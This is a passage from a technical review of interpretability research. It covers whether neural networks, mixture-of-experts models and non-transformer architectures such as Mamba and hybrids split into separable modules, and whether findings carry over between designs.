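where *W*(*Xᵢ*) is the total weight of the connections that leave a group and vol(*Xᵢ*) is the total weight attached to its neurons. Connections inside the group count twice in vol(*Xᵢ*), once at each end. If two groups each have internal connections with a total weight of 9, and connections with a total weight of 2 join them, each volume is 20 and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20, or 0.2. Dividing by the number of groups gives the average share of weight that leaves a group, here 10 per cent.

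Some clustering will appear by chance in any uneven set of weights. The team therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the clustering in the shuffled and original networks. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet were all more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Smaller convolutional networks often failed this test, and their results depended on how the team had trained them.

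The difference can be reliable but small. The team pruned one set of digit classifiers to a tenth of their weights and divided each into ten groups. The n-cut averaged 6.69, compared with 7.42 for shuffled versions. This means that about 67 per cent of the weight attached to a typical group led out of it, against 74 per cent in the shuffled versions, so a researcher could hardly study such a group alone.

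The clusters seem related to the task. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, which lets a network process the two images separately at first. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of the same digit. The study covers only image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about language models.

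### Modules defined by what they do

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued, against an earlier version of this work, that clusters of connections needn't correspond to functions. To look for functional modules directly, they froze a trained network, gave every weight an on–off switch, and trained the switches on one subtask with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights that stayed on were the module for that subtask.

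In networks trained to add and multiply, the two operations shared few weights in the hidden layers and more in the input and output layers, which is some evidence of specialisation. The researchers then trained networks to compute two separate sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with different inputs and outputs for each. One adder would have been enough, and in one version the feedforward network handled the sums one at a time, so it could have used the same adder for both. Instead, both that network and a recurrent network learned addition twice. After the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, the feedforward network got 20 per cent of first sums and 94 per cent of second sums right, while the recurrent network got 2 per cent and 100 per cent.

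This result supports premise 3, because the two adders are separable, but it weakens the hope of saving work. A researcher who fully understands one adder still has to find the other and check how it works. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks duplicate functions because learning to route data from different places to a shared module is hard. Attention heads do move data, which may be one reason GPT-2 Medium could use mostly the same heads for two different tasks.

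The two kinds of induction head in Llama-2-7b are probably the clearest example so far of functional modularity in language models, because the model can lose either kind and still perform the other's function.

### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models are structurally modular by design, because the experts in a layer have no connections to one another. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are also functionally modular.

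Early studies counted how often the router picked each expert on text from different fields. Some found that experts specialised in subjects, while others found that routing depended on the individual token. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that such counts are crude, because a maths problem may be mostly a story about apples, and an expert that the router picks may contribute almost nothing.

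They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so when a feature is active, its activation splits exactly into one term per expert:

*fᵢ* = *bᵢ* + Σ *gⱼ* (*wᵢ* · *uⱼ*)

Here *uⱼ* is the output of expert *j*, *gⱼ* is the router's weight for it, *wᵢ* is the vector that detects feature *i*, and *bᵢ* is a constant. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23 per cent. For 62 per cent of features, exactly one expert had an average share of at least a fifth.

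Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model describe up to 2,000 of the features that each expert mainly produced. For one expert, 87 per cent of the descriptions concerned Java programming. For others, the main themes were front-end web code (79 per cent), geometry (78 per cent), and arithmetic and polynomials (59 per cent). Each theme made up only 2 to 7 per cent of other experts' features. Of the 128 experts in the layer, 28 dealt mainly with computing and 20 with mathematics and reasoning, while 36 dealt with things that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and names.

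These four are selected examples, however, and another expert in the layer combined algorithms with exercise and health. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that such combinations are normal. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would pick it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. The features of an expert with one subject should fall into one cluster, and random features into about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in a layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE-1B-7B.

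They give two reasons to expect this. First, unrelated subjects seldom occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert, as with features in superposition. Second, developers train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to send tokens on one subject to many experts.

The test is somewhat biased against finding coherent experts, because 50 clusters are fine enough to split a subject like programming into several. Zhuo and colleagues also looked at what an expert produces, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at what makes the router pick it. Both studies found specialisation much finer than whole subjects. They differ mainly on whether an expert's specialities are related, which may depend on the model.

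*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in small tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical terms from suffixes such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. In the paper's examples, early layers tend to handle parts of words, middle layers grammar, later layers subject knowledge, and the last layers formatting.

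Topic, syntax and token each explain some of how experts specialise, but none describes experts in general. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports a "standing committee" of experts that are active together whatever the subject, so some groups of experts may not specialise by subject at all. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors, and there is no reason to expect that geometry to match human categories unless developers train for it.

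### Whether experts are easier to explain than dense layers

Herbst and colleagues also compared experts with ordinary, or dense, feed-forward layers in 12 models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from 1 to 64 neurons. If a classifier does nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, the network probably has a neuron for that concept. Single neurons in experts often did almost as well as larger sets, while single neurons in dense layers did much worse. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. This agrees with *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), which found less superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones.

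The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer in a dense model but the best expert in any layer of a mixture of experts. The best of thousands of experts will tend to score higher than the best of a few dozen layers. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which may make a concept easier to pick out. Their comparison of OLMoE with a dense model of similar total size doesn't remove either problem.

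Whole experts may also be easier to describe, but how well the descriptions score depends on the test. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert from the 20 passages where it had the largest effect. A second model used the label to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most experts in three models, including OLMoE, scored above 0.8 out of 1. Lasy and colleagues instead tested how well an explanation predicts the router's choices, and the average score was 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. Explanations based only on which tokens an expert receives scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b. A label based on the passages where an expert has the largest effect may miss much of what it does elsewhere, just as the name "successor head" misses much of what that head does.

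Herbst and colleagues tried to show that the labels describe the experts' causal effects on the model's output. They wrote sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, and in most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert.

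### Removing experts

A stronger test is to remove experts and see what the model can no longer do. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this with the 218-billion-parameter model Command A+. They used routing to pick 16 experts for each of six languages or abilities, and fixed their predictions before removing anything. A group counted as a module if removing it damaged its own ability more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged any other ability at most a third as much as its own. In the strict version, this also had to hold at the unfavourable ends of the margins of error. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats.

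| Experts removed | Rise on own material | Threshold from random removals | Largest rise elsewhere | Passed strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported | No |

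Without the margins of error, Spanish and mathematics would also have passed, but Spanish would have passed by only 0.002 and code would have failed by only 0.009. The results also changed with the measure. When Salomone and colleagues scored answers instead of loss, removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 on a general test, but the tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively.

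For five of the six groups, removing the group damaged its own ability more than removing random experts did, so the experts do specialise. But most of the groups aren't separate enough for a researcher to study one and ignore the others. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while mathematics and code share reasoning steps. That doesn't explain the result for Chinese, which also has a distinctive script. The study covers only one model, and grouping the experts by something other than routing might have produced more separate modules.

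Single experts often seem dispensable. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compared removing an expert linked to a concept with removing a similar expert that wasn't, and found no reliable difference in how well the model handled the concept. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers tested, this raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. *UniPool* (2026) reports that picking experts at random in one of the deeper layers lowered three models' accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

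All these tests disturbed one layer at a time. *Less is MoE* (2026) found that removing a quarter to half of a model's experts made it fail at tasks that require long answers. The experts therefore matter collectively, even if the rest of the model can compensate for a disturbance in one layer.

Facts may be more localised than general abilities. A model can answer a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses this inconsistency to find the experts that the correct answer depends on. Removing those experts made the model fail on the question much more often than removing random ones did, though far from always. The method worked less well for facts that the model gave correctly in more than 80 per cent of the languages, perhaps because the model stores them in more than one place.

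### Self-repair

A model can survive the loss of a part partly because later parts change what they do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated, even though the developers hadn't trained the model with dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, so it might teach a network to cope with losses.

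Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete, though it varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the loss. In one of the two mechanisms they identified, a small number of neurons change their output when the head is missing.

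The other comes from the final normalisation. Suppose the last vector has a length of 10 and a component of 5 in the direction of "Paris", of which one head supplies 2. Normalisation divides by the length, which gives "Paris" a score of 0.5. Removing the head cuts the component to 3, which would give a score of 0.3 if the length stayed at 10. But the vector also gets shorter, say 8, so the score is 3/8, or about 0.38. More than a third of the expected loss has disappeared, even though no other part has learned to act as a backup.

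Self-repair means that removing a part is a poor way to measure what it normally does. An attention head may supply the answer on every ordinary run and still seem unimportant when removed, because a later layer then supplies the answer instead. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the head's direct contribution to the output, excluding its effects through later layers. They can also remove the head and its backups together, but only if they know which parts are the backups.

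*The Hydra Effect* also gives some evidence for modularity. Removing one layer usually affected only a few later layers, so the layers were fairly loosely coupled. A researcher may therefore need to check only a handful of other components, rather than all of them.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Superposition also makes parts harder to separate, because removing a polysemantic neuron damages every feature it helps to store. Features might still form modules even if neurons don't.

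*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally against clean modules. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis holds that ordinary training tends to break one function into disconnected, redundant pieces and entangle them with pieces of other functions. Behaviours that should be independent then affect each other in odd ways. If so, a researcher who finds a neat part has probably found only a fragment of what the model uses for that job, and the fragment may also serve other functions. The paper contrasts this with the widespread belief that representations improve as models grow.

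The networks that learned addition twice are a good example of fracture, and the overlap between mathematics and general reasoning in Command A+ may be an example of entanglement. But the two kinds of induction head in Llama-2-7b can be separated, and most pairs of experts in Qwen3 share almost no features. These examples don't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it describes a tendency and allows exceptions. Redundancy can also be benign, because a model with two routes to an answer is less likely to fail.

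Evidence that models arrange information similarly also does little to show whether they divide into separable modules, because models with similar arrangements can perform different computations. A better test would be to count how many separate parts carry out the same function in models of different sizes. A lower count in larger models would support the optimists.

### Building modularity in

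Developers could also train networks to be modular from the start. Filan and colleagues tried this by randomly assigning neurons to ten groups before training and weakening the connections between groups. This made fully connected networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect on convolutional networks.

In the most thorough attempt with language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, whereas a mixture of experts has few zero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream,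 which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

The models learned from Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's units badly damaged performance on its task.

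The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the type of closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The components of another circuit, which counts nested brackets, have 283, so even these circuits are far from isolated. Some of their units also have other functions when the model processes ordinary code.

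The team used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

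Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best dense ones. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this tradeoff, but the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to Barez and colleagues, that limit still held in late 2026.

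Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a four-layer model, but the method offers a way to use sparse models without replacing dense ones.

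A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including one of OpenAI's coding models, have meanings of their own. The fraction was far lower in the dense comparison models, which included Pythia-70m.

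## Whether findings survive a change of design

Nearly all the evidence that models develop the same parts comes from transformers with softmax attention, and by late 2026 many developers were changing that design. If a model without attention heads learns the same features and procedures, then those features and procedures probably depend more on the training text than on the architecture, and existing findings should stay useful. If it learns different ones, researchers may have to start again with each new design. The most studied test case is Mamba, a language model with no attention.

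### Mamba, a model without attention

A transformer's attention heads store a key and a value for every earlier token. Mamba keeps only a state, a set of numbers whose size never grows, and updates it at each token:

*hₜ* = *aₜ* *hₜ₋₁* + *bₜ*

The factor *aₜ* sets how much of the old state the model keeps, and *bₜ* is what it adds. Mamba computes both from the text, so it can keep a name and quickly discard a comma. Before each update, a convolution blends the token's vector with those of the previous three tokens. After the update, a gate scales the result, and the block adds it to the residual stream. One block replaces both the attention layer and the feed-forward layer.

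A list of attention heads to look for is therefore useless in Mamba. But Mamba has a residual stream, so methods that work on it still apply, as researchers confirmed early. In 2024, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau located and edited facts in Mamba, and Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried transformer tools on recurrent models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of these tools: the tuned lens, which estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, and contrastive activation addition, which steers a model with the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that several methods carried over. So researchers can use familiar tools on Mamba, but may not find the same things with them.

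### Features shared with Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each block of both models, then ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

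The best correlations averaged 0.681. With random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, the average would exceed 0.196 less than 1 per cent of the time. Neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291. The table compares the change of design with two smaller changes and includes results for models with 2.8 billion parameters.

| What Pythia's features are matched with | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8 billion parameters |
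|---|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| A Pythia model from another training run | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

The small Mamba falls 0.319 short of a perfect score of 1. Most of that shortfall, 0.275, also appears between two Pythia models, and more than half of it appears between two sets of autoencoders trained on one model. The change of design accounts for only the remaining 0.044. In the larger models it accounts for 0.055, which is more than the effect of a new training run. For over 60 per cent of the small Pythia model's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia.

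The comparison may slightly favour Mamba. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had twice as many Mamba features to choose from, and the best match from a larger set tends to score higher. Results also depend on which designs are compared. RWKV, another recurrent model, matched Pythia less well. The average best correlation was 0.61 when matching Pythia's features to RWKV's, and only 0.49 in the other direction.

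Simple features matched best. A Pythia feature for the phrase "more or less" had a close counterpart in Mamba, whereas the closest match for a feature representing certain kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and hymns, was a Mamba feature that responded to long words connected with books, videos and events. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, the more complex ones had lower correlations, but the same pattern appeared between two Pythia models, so the difference in design can't be the main reason. Two features may track the same broad theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation.

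For the same reason, Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one design. A weak match might mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that Mamba has it with a different emphasis. They also acknowledge that autoencoders may miss rare features, and that the rare features might differ between the models. The study therefore provides good evidence that simple, common features survive a change of design, but little evidence about other features.

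Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in Pythia's third layer, out of 12, was most likely to have its counterpart around Mamba's sixth layer, out of 24. A researcher who finds a feature in one model therefore knows roughly where to look for its counterpart in the other.

### The same procedure, one token late

Mamba can also continue a repeated sequence, which transformers do with a previous-token head and an induction head. Wang and colleagues traced how it does so with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change can spread only along chosen routes. In the sequence "Mrs", "Quill", "waved", ".", "Mrs", where the next token should be "Quill", their results amount to the following:

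1. The state in layer 17 matters most. Replacing it just before the second "Mrs" with the state from a sequence containing a different name did more damage to the prediction than replacing the state in any other layer.
2. The important information enters that state at "waved". Changing what the layer wrote at other tokens made little difference.
3. What the layer writes at "waved" depends on both "Mrs" and "Quill", because the convolution blends the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

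Mamba thus stores "Quill" together with the word before it, and retrieves it when that word appears again. A transformer needs two attention layers for this. In Mamba, the convolution replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough, much as it was in the one-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues modified.

The main difference is that Mamba stores the two words one token later than it could, since the convolution at "Quill" already covers both. Wang and colleagues don't know why, though they saw signs of the same delay in the name task about Mary and John. A researcher who tested only "Quill", where a transformer's induction head would find its match, could wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

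The two designs share an algorithm at the level of which words the model links and when it retrieves them. But Wang and colleagues say their evidence is qualitative, because they had no automated way to measure how similar the circuits are. It also comes from one small model and one of the simplest known circuits.

### The figure of 5 per cent

Mohan and colleagues report that only 5 per cent of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer, which seems to contradict all this. They give the figure in an appendix, without defining "transferable" or describing a test there. In the same passage they report an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23, and conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

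Wang and colleagues compared Mamba with a transformer trained on the same text. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with a GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so their models differed in data as well as design.

Their autoencoder was also unusual because it compressed a vector of 768 numbers to 230, whereas Wang and colleagues expanded a vector of the same size to 24,576. If a model stores thousands of features in superposition, each of the 230 dictionary entries has to blend many of them. Two models with identical features could then have dictionaries with little in common.

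Both results could be true even without these differences. A correlation shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but "transferable" might mean something stricter, such as that a feature taken from one model has the right effect in the other. Lan and colleagues found pairs of transformer layers whose features were active at similar times but arranged quite differently. Such features would correlate but probably not transfer in this stricter sense. Mohan and colleagues reported high activation similarity and low functional similarity, which fits this reading, but without a definition of "transferable" it is only a guess.

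There are other reasons to treat the paper's numbers with caution. It reports perfect accuracy for the 130-million-parameter Mamba on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, although the inputs were cut to 256 tokens. It also argues that Mamba concentrates facts in a small part of its state. Its evidence is that disturbing certain dimensions made Mamba much worse at predicting facts such as capital cities, while a similar disturbance barely hurt the transformer. But the paper's method classed 668 of the 768 dimensions as sensitive, and damaging most of a layer would probably hurt any model.

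The results therefore don't conflict in any way that can be checked. Wang and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to whether a feature will be present. Someone could test whether a feature can be transferred by fitting a linear map between a transformer and a Mamba model, as Armstrong and colleagues did between transformers, and seeing whether a steering direction from one model still works in the other.

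### Linear attention and its hidden weights

Few large models of 2026 drop attention completely. Many replace most of it with linear attention, which works somewhat like Mamba but keeps queries, keys and values. Instead of storing each token's key and value separately, a head adds their product to a running matrix:

*Sₜ* = *g* *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜ* *kₜ*ᵀ

The term *vₜ* *kₜ*ᵀ is a table of the products of each entry of the value with each entry of the key, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the contributions of earlier tokens. In practice *g* usually varies from token to token. The head's output is *Sₜ* *qₜ*, the matrix times the current query.

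Researchers recognise induction and retrieval heads by the earlier tokens they attend to, but a running matrix has no list of earlier tokens and no pattern to inspect. Researchers can recover one, however, by writing out how the matrix was built:

*oₜ* = Σ *gᵗ⁻ˢ* (*kₛ* · *qₜ*) *vₛ*

The sum runs over all tokens *s* up to the current one, *t*. The factor multiplying *vₛ* is in effect the attention weight from token *t* to token *s*. If *g* is 0.9 and the key-query score is 1, the weight is 0.9 for the previous token, 0.35 for the token ten back, and about 0.00003 for the token a hundred back. Mohan and colleagues use a similar formula from Ali and colleagues for Mamba, with a term that fades in the same way.

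These implicit weights account exactly for the output, but unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and needn't sum to one. When no token is relevant, a head can output a vector near zero, so it has less need for an attention sink, and findings about sinks may not apply to it.

Stored items also interfere with each other. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), nothing has faded yet, and the query is (1, 0). The head returns the first value plus 0.6 times the second. A softmax head could avoid most of this mixing by making its scores larger. If they were 10 and 6, the first token would get 98 per cent of the attention. A running matrix can keep items fully separate only if their keys are at right angles, and there can be only as many such keys as each key has entries.

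In Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention used in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the head partly erases what it stored under a similar key before writing something new. If a program sets *x* to 3 and later to 5, the second line can remove the first value. Researchers can still write out the formula, but the weight on the first line now depends on every token in between. If they see a low weight there, they have to find out whether the query didn't match or a later token erased the entry.

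### How hybrid models look things up

Hybrid models combine a few softmax attention layers with linear attention or other recurrent layers. The softmax layers are usually thought to retrieve facts from the prompt. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests the stricter claim that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. If this were true, researchers studying how a hybrid finds a fact in its prompt could ignore most of its layers.

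Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, needs both softmax and linear attention to look up a value in a list. They gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, three out of four layers use linear attention and the rest use softmax attention. When they cut the model off after different layers, it did no better than chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. Softmax attention therefore does the lookup. But switching off the linear attention in the first three layers, with every softmax layer intact, reduced accuracy from 100 to 1 per cent.

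The linear layers just before the reader determine what it looks for. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same list, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". They copied the output of layers 16 to 18 at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then answered the first question, even though the prompt still asked the second. No other group of linear layers had this effect.

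Removing the same layers left accuracy at 100 per cent, because later softmax layers found the answer instead. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because the removal also cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Self-repair, which researchers first saw in ordinary transformers, evidently occurs in hybrids too.

When Zeng and colleagues replaced the first three layers with a simple linear map that treats each token separately, instead of removing them, the model went back to answering every question correctly. However, its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts) rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so those layers also do processing that this task doesn't need.

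Zeng and colleagues also moved the part between two model families. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids use Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, where Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. Removing the layers before the reader reduced a small Granite model's accuracy to zero. Putting Qwen's layers in their place restored it to between 92 and 94 per cent, without changing either model's weights. This is a much stricter test than a correlation between features, because the borrowed part has to work in the other model. But separately trained models have different axes, so the transplant needs a translation between them. The result is most convincing if that translation is simple. In larger Qwen3.5 models, the job is spread over several groups of linear layers, each guiding a different reader.

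Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Key Handoff*, using two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first identify Alice. They asked whether the model's vector at each layer contains the name, the final answer, or the position of the relevant sentence.

They built pairs of stories in which each possibility would produce a different answer. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, and line 14 puts her in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and line 14 puts Bob in the kitchen. They copied the last token's vector from the first story into the second at one layer and let the model finish. An answer of "office" means the vector already held the answer, "garden" means it held Alice's name, and "kitchen" means it pointed to line 14.

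In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, the effect of the name grew until the last attention layer, after which the effect of the answer replaced it. Attention layers did 95 per cent of this conversion, although they are only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of certain recurrent layers with those from a story about Bob, the lookup partly shifted from Alice to Bob. So the recurrent layers carry the name to an attention layer, which finds the place that goes with it.

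The same conversion appeared in all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers. At least for this task, models of different designs use the same two steps. The second step took place in about two attention layers in models that alternate recurrent and attention layers, but was spread over the equivalent of three to eight in models with attention in every layer. The models were also trained differently, so design may not be the only cause of this difference.

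Kale and colleagues found an important exception. They wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the model answering with the new fact by between 1.3 and 2.7. These four models can retrieve a little without attention, which a search for retrieval heads would miss. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids could do this, so models with similar designs can still develop different mechanisms.

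### Several residual streams

Tencent's Hy4 has four residual streams instead of one, an arrangement known as hyper-connections. Each layer reads a blend of the streams. The model then mixes the streams with one another and adds a share of the layer's output to each:

*xᵢ*(next) = Σ *Mᵢⱼ* *xⱼ* + *wᵢ* Layer(Σ *pⱼ* *xⱼ*)

Both sums run over the streams. The weights *pⱼ* determine what the layer reads, the table *M* determines how the streams mix, and the weights *wᵢ* determine how much of the output each stream receives.

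In an ordinary transformer, researchers can split the final vector into contributions from heads and layers, because later layers only add to the residual stream. With hyper-connections, the mixing between parallel streams changes earlier contributions at every step, even if no later layer acts on them.

Some designs constrain the mixing to keep training stable. The entries of *M* can't be negative, and every row and column must sum to one, so mixing preserves the total of the streams. Suppose two streams have values of 6 and 2, and each keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of the other's. They become 5 and 3, and the total is still 8. If the columns of *M* didn't sum to one, the total could grow or shrink at every layer.

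Under this constraint, the total changes only when a layer adds something to it:

total(next) = total + (Σ *wᵢ*) Layer(…)

It therefore behaves like the single stream of an ordinary transformer. If the model adds up its streams before the final matrix, researchers can still split the output into contributions from each layer.

The total doesn't show what each layer reads, though. Streams of 5 and 3 have the same total as streams of 3 and 5, but a layer that reads only the first stream receives 5 in one case and 3 in the other. The constraint doesn't preserve the difference between streams either. In the example, one step shrinks the gap from 4 to 2, and ten such steps would shrink it from 4 to about 0.004. Information that depends on which stream holds it may therefore fade unless the model learns to mix the streams less.

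To study what passes between layers, researchers would have to treat the four streams as one vector four times as long. Activation patching works on such a vector unchanged, and sparse autoencoders should too, though they would need more compute. Researchers can also trace a layer's contribution forward by multiplying it by each later mixing table, but in versions where the model computes *M* from the input, they have to do this separately for each token. All of this follows from the equations. No interpretability study of Hy4 seems to be public, so it is unknown whether its streams take on different roles or carry much the same information.

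### Layers that run more than once

In most transformers, each head runs once per token, so "the third head of layer 30" identifies both a set of weights and a step in the computation. A looped model such as GLM-5.4 or Inkling 2 Mini applies the same weights at two or more steps, and they may do something different each time.

Induction shows how this could happen. It ordinarily takes two attention layers, but suppose a model runs a single layer twice, and that layer contains both a previous-token head and an induction head. On the first pass, the previous-token head adds a copy of "Mrs" to the vector for "Quill", while the induction head finds no match. On the second pass, the induction head finds the copy, so induction depends on that head only on the second pass.

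This affects some methods more than others. Tests that use only weights, like the one for successor heads, give one result for both passes, so they can't show which pass a head matters on. Switching off a head removes it from both passes, so the damage can't be assigned to either. Averaging activity over both passes would make the induction head in the example look half as active as it is on the pass where it matters.

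Researchers can handle this by treating each of GLM-5.4's 106 steps as a separate layer, even though some of them have identical weights. They can then patch or switch off a head on one pass and leave it unchanged on the other. An autoencoder trained on the first pass may not work on the second, because the vectors change between passes, so researchers would need to check it on both.

Looping also helps interpretation because a looped model has fewer distinct weights to explain than an ordinary model with the same number of steps. The same matrices read the residual stream on every pass, so once a researcher knows which direction a head responds to, they know it for all passes. How much this helps depends on whether the repeated layers mostly refine one result or do separate jobs. As with Hy4, there seems to be no public study that settles this for GLM-5.4 or Inkling 2 Mini.

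### Text written in several rounds

Diffusion language models change the order in which text is generated. They start with a text in which some or all of the tokens are blank, fill in some of the blanks, and repeat until none are left. Many use ordinary transformer blocks, so each round uses a residual stream, attention heads and feed-forward layers. But the computation at each position can use later tokens as well as earlier ones.

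A model that can read text on both sides of a gap can fill in the blank in "Mrs ___ waved. Mrs Quill" by copying the name from later in the text, which a model that writes from left to right can't do. The standard tests for attention heads in left-to-right models check only for copying from earlier text. For example, a test that measures how well a head continues the second copy of a random sequence would miss a head that uses the second copy to fill gaps in the first.

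If the model fills in "Quill" in the first round, the word becomes part of its input in the second. Some of the steps towards the final answer then appear in the text, where anyone can read them, while the rest take place inside a single round. A patching experiment therefore has to specify the round as well as the layer and the token. A change in an early round can also alter which words the model fills in next, so the two runs no longer process the same text.

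A part that is essential in a model that writes from left to right can be nearly dispensable in a diffusion model, even when both are built from the same blocks. Attention sinks seem to be an example.

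## How far a finding in one model can be relied on in another

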